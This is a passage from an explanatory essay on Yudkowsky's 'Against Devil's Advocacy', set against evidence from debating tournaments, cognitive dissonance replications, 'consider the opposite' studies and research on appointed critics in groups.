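# Yudkowsky's "Against Devil's Advocacy" and the evidence on arguing for what you do not believe

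## What does "Against Devil's Advocacy" argue?

"Against Devil's Advocacy" is an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, published on 9 June 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in thinking. A devil's advocate argues against a view or a plan as a role or an exercise, whether or not they believe the objections. Many people recommend the practice as a guard against one-sided thinking. Yudkowsky considers it a poor substitute for genuine doubt, which means actually thinking that a view you lean against might be true.

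### The quarrel behind the post

"Against Devil's Advocacy" responds to a five-year-old book review, the philosopher Michael Ruse's 2003 review of Richard Dawkins's essay collection *A Devil's Chaplain* in American Scientist. Ruse opened by recalling that Dawkins, who was and remained his friend, had once publicly called him a "creep" for defending a position he did not hold in a public discussion. Ruse saw nothing odd in what he had done. He wrote that philosophers do it all the time as a version of the reductio ad absurdum, which assumes a claim in order to derive something absurd from it. They do it to stir up debate, especially in the classroom, and to find out how far a position will go before it collapses, and why. He admitted that they also do it out of bloody-mindedness, because they like to rile the opposition. Dawkins could not endorse a falsehood even for the sake of argument,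 and Ruse attributed this to a moral purity that some people would call rigidity.

Ruse says in the review that he shares nearly all of Dawkins's unbelief, so the two men were not quarrelling about religion as such. He later objects that Dawkins dismisses Christian doctrine without answering its ablest defenders, such as the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who argues that belief in other people's minds takes a leap of faith much like belief in God. Ruse could therefore make a more serious charge than rigidity, which is that someone who never argues the other side may not know that side's best arguments.

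Yudkowsky took up the story and sided with Dawkins. (He misspells Ruse as "Rose" in places, and many of the early commenters copied the slip.)

### The cake in the asteroid belt

Yudkowsky starts with a childhood memory. His father, teaching him to be sceptical, offered the hypothesis that the asteroid belt contains an object a foot across made entirely of chocolate cake. Nobody could refute this without searching the whole belt, but nobody has a good argument for it either. The boy looked for one anyway and found it at once. His argument was that the cake is a classic example of a bad hypothesis, so if anyone ever invents a time machine, some prankster will use it to put a cake in the asteroid belt in the twentieth century, and the hypothesis will have been true all along.

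From this he learned that he could invent arguments for anything on request. Yudkowsky calls this rationalization, which means starting from a fixed conclusion and searching for arguments to support it. He writes that it felt different from real thinking, which could force him to accept an answer he didn't like, because this fake thinking could support any answer. He recalls resolving even then to avoid it, though he thinks he may be misremembering. One of the main reasons he gives for his later break with Judaism is that the ancient rabbis' elaborate arguments and counterarguments looked to him like the cake argument, made by people who had forgotten they were playing a game.

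One commenter doubted that feeling forced to a conclusion is a reliable sign of real thinking. A person can have that feeling and still be wrong about the facts. Some people also enjoy reasoning their way to outrageous conclusions, and being driven there is part of the pleasure. The commenter's example was the philosopher Colin McGinn, who was drawn to philosophy by this experience.

Yudkowsky does not tell people to stop looking for contrary evidence. He mocks an imaginary believer in fairies who refuses to look for arguments against them, reasoning that a believer should not expect to find any. He also grants that playing devil's advocate may help students who have never thought of looking for arguments on both sides, but he would rather first teach them that policy debates should not appear one-sided. A single action has many consequences, so someone who can think of no strong argument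 against a favourite policy has very likely missed something. But a question of fact, such as whether there is a cake in the asteroid belt, has one right answer, and the wrong one need not have any good arguments for it.

Yudkowsky has less hope for practised reasoners. He writes that playing devil's advocate out of duty won't get them out of a rut, because they will unknowingly avoid the objections that make them nervous and then feel they have done enough. He thinks they need real doubt and curiosity, which would let them look into the contrary position because it might be true. The American philosopher Charles Peirce made a similar complaint in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), calling Descartes's programme of doubting everything at the outset "a mere self-deception, and not real doubt". Peirce held that people come to doubt a belief when they find a positive reason to,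 and that a maxim cannot give them one.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with two of his own opinions. One concerns the date of the Singularity, roughly the point at which technology produces minds smarter than human ones. He can think of plausible arguments that it is ten, twenty, thirty or forty years away. He can easily argue that it will take more than fifty years and, with some effort, more than a hundred. He can even argue that it is two minutes away, because a covert project might be just finishing. He says each doubt he follows leads him to a genuine argument because he doesn't know the date, not because he is clever.

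His other example is the proposition that no mind could be substantially stronger than a human one, and he gets stuck trying to argue for it. He thinks the human brain is just barely able to run a technological civilization, and he has trouble believing that it is also the upper limit of intelligence. He writes that anyone who wants that case made should find someone who believes it, and he half offers his failure to argue for it as his reason for not believing it. A commenter replied that ease of visualization is a bad test of truth, since a chocolate cake among the asteroids is much easier to picture than an entire asteroid belt without one.

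### Three claims in one post

The post runs together at least three claims, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others:

(a) Arguments from someone who can argue any side equally well carry no weight.

(b) A practised reasoner who plays devil's advocate will avoid the objections that really worry them.

(c) People who can argue for any position may mistake that skill for thinking, or may give up on reason once they discover they have the skill.

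Yudkowsky bases (c) on personal observation, saying he knows people whose sanity this discovery destroyed. They concluded that one can argue for God's existence as easily as against it, that argument is therefore pointless, and that they might as well believe whatever they wanted. He doesn't say how many people he means or how he knows that this discovery did the damage. In another anecdote, a commenter came away from a school debating team with the impression that the exercise could corrupt people, because the team had to argue for whatever position it was given.

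Yudkowsky's own experience suggests the opposite. He could easily argue for the cake, and he reports that he never for a moment started to think there might really be one. He thinks this ease protected him, and that if he had been less imaginative and more easily stumped, he might have confused the activity with thinking. If he is right, the people most at risk are those who find arguing for an assigned side moderately hard. A psychologist could test this prediction, but one man's recollection of his childhood is weak evidence for it.

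Claim (b) is also about psychology, and Yudkowsky offers no evidence for it beyond its plausibility. One commenter objected that ruts come in different depths. A mechanical habit of looking for evidence against one's current leaning might well get someone out of a shallow rut, even if it fails in a deep one. Yudkowsky partly admits this in his concession about students.

### What a clever arguer's case is worth

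Claim (a) is about evidence, so it can be treated more exactly. Yudkowsky writes that every chess grandmaster can play both black and white, but that in reasoning "a soldier who fights with equal strength on any side has zero force".

The argument builds on *The Bottom Line*, which Yudkowsky wrote the year before. In that essay, two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one of them contains a diamond. A clever arguer offers his services to the owner who will pay more, and the owner of box B outbids the owner of box A. The arguer first writes at the bottom of his page that box B contains the diamond. He then fills the space above with every sign that favours B, such as a blue stamp of the kind more common on boxes with diamonds, and leaves out every sign that favours A. A curious inquirer lists all the signs on both boxes before writing down an estimate, say 85 per cent for B. The inquirer's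 estimate would have changed if the signs had been different, but the arguer would have written the same conclusion anyway, so his conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more.

A likelihood ratio expresses how much an observation should move a belief. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(good case | claim true) / P(good case | claim false)

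A listener updates by multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio. If an arguer is so skilled that he produces a good case with probability 0.9 whether the claim is true or false, the ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and hearing a good case from him should not change the listener's odds. If a less skilled arguer finds a good case with probability 0.8 when the claim is true and 0.2 when it is false, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A listener who gave the claim a 10 per cent chance starts from odds of 1 to 9, moves to 4 to 9, and ends at 4/13, or about 31 per cent. If this arguer tries and fails to find a good case, the ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, and the listener's 10 per cent should drop to just under 3 per cent.

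Claim (a) is therefore true, almost by definition, of anybody whose ratio is exactly 1. The cake story does little to show how many people come close to that. The boy thought of an argument instantly, but it was a terrible one, and he would presumably have failed if he had needed to convince an astronomer. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, the blogger dkl9 (2023) argues against *The Bottom Line* that for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources cannot make a convincing case, so the ratio will usually be above 1. If it is easy to make a case for a falsehood that convinces an audience, the problem is that the audience is convinced by the wrong things.

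Yudkowsky had worked through some of this in another essay from the same week, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). He imagines a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with the two possibilities equally likely at the start. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. He tosses it ten times, truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads, and asks what the listener should conclude.

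If he would have reported those three tosses however they landed, the odds are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, in favour of a heads-heavy coin. If his rule is to report every head and no tails, the other seven tosses must have been tails, and the odds are 2³/2⁷, or 1 to 16. If he speaks only when the full record makes a heads-heavy coin more than 98 per cent likely, the odds are better than 49 to 1. The three reported facts are the same and true in every case, so the listener also has to weigh the rule the speaker used to choose them.

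The same goes for a hired arguer, as a commenter called "g" explained under the essay. If the arguer's points are about as good as one would expect from someone of that skill when the evidence is evenly balanced, belief should stay where it is. Better points should raise it and worse points should lower it. Yudkowsky wrote in the same thread that a listener's confidence in box B should climb with each point the arguer makes, then drop steeply when he gets to "therefore", because the listener learns that he has no more points to make. On this account even a paid arguer's performance carries information, which is hard to reconcile with reading "zero force" as a rule without exceptions.

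### Checking the argument apart from the arguer

A more basic objection to claim (a) is that a listener can often check the content of an argument without knowing why someone made it. If a devil's advocate points out that a bridge design ignores wind load, the engineers can check the design, whatever the advocate's motive.

Yudkowsky agrees, at least in his other writing. He closes *The Bottom Line* by warning against dismissing an opponent as a clever arguer. If the world's cleverest arguer points out that the sun is shining, it is probably still daytime. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* adds that someone who already knows the strongest points on their own side has no reason to suppose that an opponent's selective case hides more of them, so the opponent's facts still count against their view. Someone hearing only one side of an unfamiliar question is in a much weaker position and should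 be wary. Courts deal with this problem by pairing two biased advocates, each with a motive to bring out what the other omits. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as one curious inquirer for the two boxes, but less well for questions with many sides or with answers that neither party has thought of.

He gave the point a formal shape in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, also from 2007. Suppose a lawn sprinkler, while it is running, makes the pavement slippery 90 per cent of the time, and that it runs for a tenth of the night. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 per cent. Once they know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90 per cent, and learning that it is also night adds nothing. Knowledge of the sprinkler "screens off" knowledge of the hour. Expert opinion works in the same way, on Yudkowsky's account. The truth of a claim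 tends to give rise to good arguments, and good arguments persuade experts, so for a listener who fully understands the argument:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent present equally good technical cases, and the references check out, the geologist is at most slightly more credible. The essay is about authority, but its reasoning also applies to sincerity. Whether the speaker believes a fully stated argument should matter little to someone who can check it.

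However, "fully stated" is a hard condition to meet. Yudkowsky allows that nobody can do entirely without authority, since a real expert is more likely to know of counterevidence and may rely on judgement that took thirty years to form. Hanson went further in a comment, saying that the arguments people present are often only a small fraction of what convinced them. A sincere dissenter's belief is therefore a clue that they have unstated reasons, while a person playing a role may have none beyond the stated argument. So claim (a) has some force when the listener has to take things on trust, but very little when the listener can check.

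### Ruse's side of the case

Several commenters in 2008 thought that Yudkowsky had answered a question Ruse never raised. Ruse was defending something he did in public, before students and opponents, while the post is mostly about how one person reasons privately. Dawkins's objection might also be about public argument. One commenter suggested that Dawkins fears people will seize on any concession, and someone could have that fear while still having plenty of doubt. Another pointed out that "I'm just playing devil's advocate" often introduces sound evidence against what the group has just agreed, with no rationalizing involved. Yudkowsky later added a note to the post admitting that he hadn't been thinking about devil's advocacy as a social process, and credited the point to a blogger named Brandon.

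Other readers argued that one has to be able to state a view in order to answer it. One of them used Dawkins as the example. In *The Blind Watchmaker* Dawkins had answered the creationists' watchmaker analogy far better than other defenders of evolution did, and this commenter thought he could only have done so by first arguing the creationist side in his own mind. Heterodox Academy's *All Minus One*, a classroom exercise based on John Stuart Mill, quotes Mill's advice that where important truths have no opponents we should imagine some, and supply them with the best arguments that "the most skillful devil's advocate can conjure up". Yudkowsky's advice to "find someone who really believes it" works well when such a person exists and will talk to you, but Mill's also covers the case where there is no such person. Still, understanding a view well enough to state it does not require pretending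 to hold it, so Yudkowsky could accept most of what these readers wanted and still object to the pretence.

Academic philosophers have also defended arguing for what one does not believe. Zach Barnett's *Philosophy Without Belief* starts from conciliationism, the view that a person should withhold belief in the face of disagreement under certain conditions, typically that her opponents are as trustworthy on the question as she is. Philosophers disagree about most of what they study, so on this view they should not believe many of their own controversial theses. They therefore seem irrational if they believe these theses and insincere if they defend them without believing them. Barnett proposes that a philosopher should defend whatever position the direct arguments seem to her to favour, ignoring how many colleagues agree. Her overall opinion, the one she would bet on, still takes her colleagues'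 views into account.

Groups can gain from this. Barnett describes a team of five who vote on the answer to a logic problem. One member, Vi, gets such problems right 90 per cent of the time, and the other four each get them right 75 per cent of the time, all independently. If everybody defers to Vi, the team is right 90 per cent of the time. If each member votes for the answer she worked out herself, the majority is right about 93 per cent of the time. So a member who hears Vi vote differently should stick to her own answer, even though she now thinks it is probably wrong.

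He treats a policy expert named Gavin in a similar way. Gavin thinks the direct arguments favour a certain policy, but most other experts expect it to do harm, and he has usually been wrong when in such a minority before. If Gavin were governor, with sole power to decide, he should veto the policy. On a committee he should argue for it, because his colleagues will probably find his mistake if he has made one, and may change their minds if he hasn't.

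This seriously challenges Yudkowsky's habit of nearly equating "I don't believe it" with "I can't argue for it". Gavin argues quite well for a policy that he thinks will, on balance, do harm. But it only partly defends Ruse, because Barnett distinguishes his proposal from competitive debating, where speakers defend positions they were given. Another of his characters, Basil, solves a logic problem, gets the answer *p*, and then learns that she had taken a drug that makes people get such problems wrong at least half the time. She may now think *p* and not-*p* are equally likely. She can still defend *p* sincerely and with substance, but defending not-*p* might feel to her like trying to trick her audience. Yudkowsky felt something similar about the cake. When Ruse argues for a position he rejects in order to find its flaws, he is more like Basil defending not-*p*.

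Plakias (2022), in *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust*, gives the devil's advocate more support, arguing that authors need not believe what they publish and rejecting proposals to allow publishing without belief only in some cases. Critics reply that an author who hides real doubts about a claim withholds reasons that readers need, though this objection hardly applies to a devil's advocate who announces the role.

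## Does arguing for a view you reject change what you believe?

Yudkowsky reports that he could argue for the chocolate cake without starting to believe in it. Psychologists who put other people in a similar position usually find some self-persuasion, a shift in people's own beliefs towards the side they were told to argue. This research goes back to 1954, when Janis and King had people argue in assigned roles. Most of it tested ordinary volunteers in laboratories, so it is a poor guide to the practised reasoners Yudkowsky had in mind, for whom competitive debaters are a better comparison.

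### Four debating tournaments

For *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two held in person in Munich and Rotterdam in 2019 and two held online during the pandemic. On average, the participants had been debating for more than two years. In each round, the organisers announce a motion and randomly assign the debaters to argue for or against it. The debaters then have 15 minutes to prepare and may not look anything up. They know the assignment is random, so they can't take it as a hint about which side is right.

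The debaters filled in one survey before they knew any of the motions, another after the 15 minutes of preparation, and a third after the hour-long debate but before the judges announced the ranking. The researchers compared the two sides' answers across 19 motions. One motion, "This House regrets the EU's introduction of the freedom of movement", illustrates how the three measures worked.

The study measured factual beliefs by asking debaters for the probability that a statement useful to one side was true. In this case the statement was that more than 35 per cent of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without border checks, had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. It measured confidence by asking for the probability that teams supporting the motion would come first in at least half of the other rooms. Excluding the debaters' own room kept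 their opinion of their own talent from affecting the answer. To measure attitudes, the study had debaters choose among nine ways to divide up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one that campaigns for free movement.

The researchers paid for accuracy on the two probability questions. A debater who reported probability r won a cash prize with this chance, where R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

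chance of winning = 1 − (R − r)²

Under this rule, people have the best chance of the prize if they state their true estimate. Someone who thinks a statement is 60 per cent likely to be true and says so has, by their own estimate, a 76 per cent chance of winning. Saying 80 per cent instead would lower that chance to 72 per cent.

Before the draw, the two groups had the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation they had moved apart:

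| Measure | Gap between sides before the debate | Gap after the debate | Gap before, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | 7.2 points out of 100 | 5.1 points | 0.26 |
| Confidence in the side | 5.9 points out of 100 | 7.9 points | 0.23 |
| Charity gifts | 0.10 of a step | 0.20 of a step | 0.05 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, so the gap on the first two measures is about a quarter of the ordinary spread. Schwardmann and colleagues found that the two groups moved about equally in opposite directions, so a typical debater shifted by only three or four points. The gap in charity gifts was statistically significant after the debate but not before it.

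There is reason not to give all three measures equal weight. A debater can think a side is easier to win with, or overestimate a convenient statistic, without coming to believe in the side's cause. The charity gift comes closest to measuring what people favour, and it hardly changed before the debate. The online version may have made the result less clear, because the charity question was the most complicated and came last, under time pressure. At the two in-person tournaments, the gap was larger and statistically significant.

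On average, the effects were about 21 per cent as large as those in comparable laboratory studies. Without the tiny charity effect, the average would be about 28 per cent. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may have favoured studies with big effects, and that laboratory researchers may have picked topics on which people are easy to sway. Other researchers exactly repeated one of the laboratory experiments, a bargaining study, and found about half the original effect.

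The tournament effects still look substantial next to the effect of politics. Debaters whose own left or right leanings matched the motion differed from the others by 4.6 points in their factual beliefs. Being randomly assigned a side produced a bigger gap within a quarter of an hour. Politics mattered much more for the charity gifts.

### What the debaters failed to correct

Schwardmann and colleagues found that an hour of hearing the other side did not clearly narrow the gaps between debaters. The gap in factual beliefs shrank slightly and the other two grew slightly, but none of these changes was statistically significant. (The rise in the confidence gap looks larger in the table than it was, because the researchers measured confidence after the debate only at the online tournaments, where the gap had started at 6.9.) The debaters had been listening, since the number of opposing arguments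 they could name rose from 2.8 to 3.5. When the researchers asked about the facts again on the second day of the online tournaments, the gap was 80 per cent as large as it had been straight after the debates.

Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference either. The gap in factual beliefs barely changed. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

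The gap in factual beliefs was 10 points among debaters with less than the median number of years of experience, and about 4 points among the more experienced. The two groups hardly differed on confidence. Perhaps practice teaches people to argue a side without letting it distort their factual beliefs, or perhaps people who are swayed by their own speeches quit debating sooner. This comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

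Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the shift to how people prepare. On average, the debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Concentrating on their own side is a sensible way to use 15 minutes before a debate, but someone who has searched mostly on one side should discount what they find, as a listener should discount what Yudkowsky's clever arguer says. The debaters knew their sides had been assigned at random, yet they did not discount their own arguments enough.

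The researchers estimate that this lopsided search accounts for 14 per cent of the shift in factual beliefs, 44 per cent of the shift in confidence and 58 per cent of the small shift in charity gifts. So most of the change in factual beliefs has some other cause. Debaters may want to believe in their side because belief makes them more convincing. There is weak evidence that judges gave slightly higher marks to debaters whose beliefs already suited their assigned side. When the researchers asked judges at the online tournaments to predict the gaps, the judges guessed the gap in confidence almost exactly and overestimated the gap in factual beliefs.

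### Essays in favour of higher fees

The debaters did not necessarily disagree with the side they drew. The largest experiment on people arguing against their own view is reported in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024). Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, and the main analysis included 3,822 of them. In nearly all the laboratories, some students had five minutes to write arguments for raising their own university's tuition fees, supposedly for a committee considering the increase. The experimenters reminded some of these writers that they were free to refuse and told the others to go ahead. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for future committees to look into.

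The reminder was there to test cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their thoughts or actions conflict and may change an attitude to relieve the discomfort. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes the classic demonstration from 1959. Researchers paid people who had done a boring task either 1 dollar or 20 dollars to tell the next participant that it was interesting. Those who got 1 dollar later rated the task as more interesting than those who got 20, supposedly because the payment was too small to excuse the lie. Later researchers varied how free people felt to refuse, instead of how much they were paid. The theory predicts that students who freely agree to argue for higher fees will change their attitudes more than students who are told to, because they have no excuse for what they argued.

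Being free to refuse made little difference to the students' attitudes. On a scale from 1 to 9, where 9 means strong support for higher fees, the students who were free to refuse averaged 2.60 afterwards and those under instruction averaged 2.66. The standardized difference (the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation) was −0.03. The students who wrote about other topics averaged 2.14, and the standardized difference between them and those who were free to refuse was 0.26. Most students had also given their attitude at least a week earlier. Measured as change since then, the effect of the essay was 0.31 and the effect of choice was 0.017.

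So arguing against their own interests moved the students slightly, whether or not they felt free to refuse. The essay writers' ratings rose by about one point from their earlier answers, but the comparison group's rose by about half a point without arguing for higher fees, so only about half a point can be attributed to the essay. Both groups of essay writers remained firmly against the increase.

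The result weakens the case for dissonance as the explanation, because choice was supposed to produce the discomfort. A simpler explanation is that people who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for a policy persuade themselves a little, whether or not they chose to do it. Vaidis and colleagues consider the question unsettled. The essay writers did report more discomfort and inner conflict than the comparison group, as dissonance theory would predict. But among those who were free to refuse, the writers who felt most conflicted ended up least favourable to higher fees, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that people change their minds to escape the conflict.

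Dissonance researchers objected that the experiment had not really taken choice away. The instructed students rated their freedom to refuse at 4.44 out of 9, close to the middle of the scale, so they may have felt dissonance too. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data according to how free each student reported feeling. They found that the essay writers' attitudes moved towards the essay's position only if the writers felt they had a lot of choice.

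Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied for the replication team that this is a correlation. Students who feel strongly about fees might both feel less free when writing in favour of them and be harder to persuade. The team also reviewed 104 earlier experiments of this kind, which averaged about 17 people per condition. None had a plan registered in advance. In several, people who were told what to write had reported even higher feelings of choice, but the researchers still interpreted the results as support for the theory.

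Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, two of the critics, continue the argument in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a column carried by QOSHE. They complain that the replication team copied an experiment from a 1983 article in which only one of two experiments had worked. They also count the effect of writing the essay as a confirmed prediction. Both camps therefore agree that people shift towards what they have written, but disagree about why.

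### Which way the pull goes

Someone who plays devil's advocate against their own opinion should expect to move towards the other side. Losing a few points of confidence makes them more accurate if they were 95 per cent sure of something that deserves 80 per cent, but less accurate if the evidence justified 95 per cent. Neither experiment suggests that the shift is larger towards true positions than towards false ones, and in the tournaments a random draw decided its direction.

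These results count against the idea that devil's advocacy leaves a practised reasoner unmoved. Even the experienced debaters shifted their views during a routine exercise, with no special curiosity about the other side. But Yudkowsky's complaint was that the exercise won't get people out of a rut, and a shift of two or three points would not get anybody out of a deep one. Students who still oppose higher fees after arguing for them are in much the position he describes. The researchers also didn't check whether people had avoided the objections that worried them most, so they didn't test that part of his claim.

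Yudkowsky's more alarming suggestion, that skill in arguing for anything can ruin a person's reasoning, is about years of habit. Vaidis and colleagues measured attitudes directly after the essay, and Schwardmann and colleagues followed debaters only until the next day. Neither team measured lasting damage to how people reason. The smaller factual bias among experienced debaters does not suggest such damage, but people whose reasoning was badly damaged might well have stopped entering tournaments.

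### Considering the opposite in private

Psychologists have also asked people to consider the other side privately. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that many errors of judgement come from failing to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. They ran two experiments, one on how people read new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair as possible, which gave them no specific method to follow.

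The same remedy reduces anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against such a number were less swayed by it.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, measured how this kind of thinking affects accuracy. They asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Half the students then guessed again. The others had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and make a second guess on that basis. The researchers averaged each student's two guesses.

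Averaging helps when the two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the first guess is 110. A second guess of 80 is worse, but the average is 95, which is better than either. For such guesses, the average improves on the first as long as the second is less than three times as far from the truth. So a person can gain from taking the opposite view seriously even when it is further from the truth than their own.

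Students who argued with themselves reduced their error by 4.1 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for those who just guessed again. Of the 50 who argued with themselves, 36 improved and 12 got worse. Averaging a student's first guess with a stranger's reduced error by 7.1 points. First guesses were typically off by about 130 years, so the gain from arguing with themselves was roughly five years.

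Critics who reanalysed the data argued that even this small gain was an artefact. People who are just told to guess again often repeat their first answer, and the difference between the two groups disappeared when the critics used measures of accuracy that do not depend on how often this happens. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) cite several studies in which averaging a person's own guesses improved accuracy. Those studies are good evidence for guessing twice, but weaker evidence for the special instructions.

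In van de Calseyde and Efendić (2020), *Taking a disagreeing perspective improves the accuracy of inner crowds*, people estimated quantities such as the weight of the Liberty Bell and the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, then guessed again as a friend they often disagree with would. Over five preregistered experiments with 6,425 adults, averaging the first guess with the disagreeing friend's was more accurate than averaging it with an ordinary second guess. The researchers explain in Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'* that people got no such advantage from imagining a friend they usually agree with, so the benefit came from the disagreement rather than from taking another person's perspective. The method did much worse when the true answer lay near the end of the scale, where an opposing guess can be far off.

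Later tests of this finding have also had mixed results. A reanalysis with a stricter statistical model found no gain in accuracy. Three further preregistered experiments, with 2,884 adults, found that imagining disagreement helps on difficult questions and does harm on easier ones. This makes sense because a first guess on a hard question is likely to be far off, so a push in another direction has a fair chance of improving it. On an easy question, the first guess is probably about right already. The same is true for someone who tries to take both sides seriously on whether there is a cake in the asteroid belt.

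### When the arguments won't come

Yudkowsky failed to argue that no mind could be much stronger than a human one, and he half offers that failure as his reason for not believing the claim. Failing to find a good case for a claim is some evidence against it, but how many arguments a person finds also depends on which side they are looking for. The debaters found more arguments for whichever side they had drawn. Someone who has leaned one way for years has had much longer than 15 minutes to collect arguments for that side, so his failure to find a good case for the other may be a result of his belief and not a reason for it.

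The feeling of difficulty is an even worse guide. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that struggling to list many thoughts against a judgement can strengthen it. People seem to take the struggle as a sign that the other side has little support, when it may only reflect how many thoughts they had to list. A person who stops after two good objections could end up more doubtful than one who strains to find ten.

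Vaidis and colleagues cite research by Xu and Wegener in which people persuaded themselves more when the arguments came easily. Yudkowsky thought that the ease with which he made the cake argument had protected him from believing it, but this finding suggests that such ease is usually a risk. He may have been safe because the argument was silly and he knew it.

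## Does an appointed devil's advocate improve a group's decisions?

People usually meet a devil's advocate in a meeting or a classroom, where one person objects and the others have to answer. The group may make a better decision even if the objector learns nothing.

Brandon, the blogger whose point about this social side Yudkowsky conceded, had replied on the day the post appeared. He thought the chocolate cake example showed only that Yudkowsky would be very bad at playing devil's advocate. In Brandon's view, the job is to point out the real strengths of the opposing case and the real weaknesses of one's own, not to offer any argument that comes to mind, however absurd. This is meant to keep a bad argument from being accepted just because people like its conclusion. One person usually does this for another, who may not see the gap in his own reasoning, and someone who plays devil's advocate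 alone is imagining what such a colleague would say.

Yudkowsky worries that people avoid the objections that make them nervous. A colleague appointed as devil's advocate has less reason to be nervous about a plan that isn't hers, which partly answers this worry. But if she shares the group's beliefs and hopes, she may avoid the same objections as everyone else.

### The Church's official objector

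The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, which created the office in 1587 to look into everything negative about candidates for sainthood. The devil's advocate, formally called the promoter of the faith, looked for natural explanations of supposed miracles and selfish motives behind apparently good deeds, while an opposing advocate argued for the candidate. In The Point, the philosopher Agnes Callard bases a defence of devil's advocacy on this arrangement.

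Callard stresses that the two roles are unequal. Two contractors competing for a job each want to win, and neither is a devil's advocate. In a canonization, the group already wants someone to venerate, and the critic is there to check that enthusiasm, which doesn't require anyone to believe the critic's side. She sees defence lawyers the same way. People want someone to blame after a crime, and the defence lawyer resists that pull. The lawyer can do this without thinking the client innocent, whereas a prosecutor should believe the client is guilty.

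Callard argues that groups need such a check because their members often have more to gain from getting along than from finding the truth. They tend to discuss what most of them already know and neglect what only one or two of them know. A devil's advocate, who isn't trying to agree with anybody, is well placed to bring out the neglected facts. Prediction markets, in which people bet on an outcome, can avoid some of these biases. But Callard thinks they are the wrong tool when a group has to punish or venerate somebody, because the members then need to understand and endorse the judgement themselves. Experiments on accuracy can't refute this reason for deliberating.

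Callard argues that the office worked by pointing to 1983, when Pope John Paul II reduced the promoter's adversarial role. There were more canonizations during his papacy than in the previous four hundred years of the process. But the Church streamlined the whole route to sainthood that same year, as the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth mentions in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*. A quicker process would produce more saints even if the devil's advocate had never stopped anyone. A pope who wanted more saints could also have caused both the reform and the rise. We can't judge the office without knowing how many unworthy candidates it kept out and how many worthy ones it delayed, and we can't count either group because there is no independent test of sainthood.

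Nemeth adds that the Church later took a different approach when it was considering Mother Teresa, inviting the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. After hearing him, the Church decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth guesses that he still made the Church examine the evidence more carefully.

Callard admits that people who appoint themselves to the role often do it badly. In a university class in 1993, she argued passionately for banning devil's advocacy, saying that conversation depends on sincerity, and the class adopted the ban for the rest of the year. She was playing devil's advocate herself. She now regards this as an abuse of the role, because she won the group over when she should have raised a few concerns.

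Terzian and Corbalán (2024), in *Diabolical devil's advocates and the weaponization of illocutionary force*, describe a nastier abuse. In one of their examples, a law graduate who isn't white complains to a white friend about a stranger who said that his own son, being white, couldn't benefit from affirmative action as the graduate had. The friend, playing devil's advocate, insists on debating whether the graduate deserved the place. Terzian and Corbalán argue that announcing the role lets such a speaker deny having done anything wrong. They also point out that a devil's advocate is supposed to raise a possibility the others have neglected, and people who have heard an argument all their lives haven't neglected it. An appointed critic can't abuse the role this way as easily, because the group chooses the topic and can end the exercise.

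### Critics in the laboratory

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post had heard that the European Union's competension department was happy with its devil's advocate policy. The commenter suspected that the department was a special case, because it takes part in a judicial process and an internal critic prepares it for hostile questions. The commenter also asked whether anyone had researched the subject, which management researchers had been doing for decades. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies since 1969, when Richard Mason published his study of dialectical inquiry, a method of challenging a plan with a full counter-plan.

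Suppose a firm is deciding whether to build a second factory. In what researchers call the expert approach, an adviser recommends building it and lists the assumptions behind the recommendation, such as continued growth in demand. The group then decides without assigning anyone to argue against the adviser.

Devil's advocacy starts from the same recommendation, but one person or half the group attacks it without proposing an alternative. They might object that the growth figures come from a single good year. The group then has to repair the recommendation or drop it.

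In dialectical inquiry, the critics state the opposite assumptions, for example that demand will fall, and build a rival plan on them, such as renting space for a year. The two sides debate both plans, agree on which assumptions to accept, and write a recommendation based on those. This is closer to Callard's two contractors, since each side has its own plan to defend.

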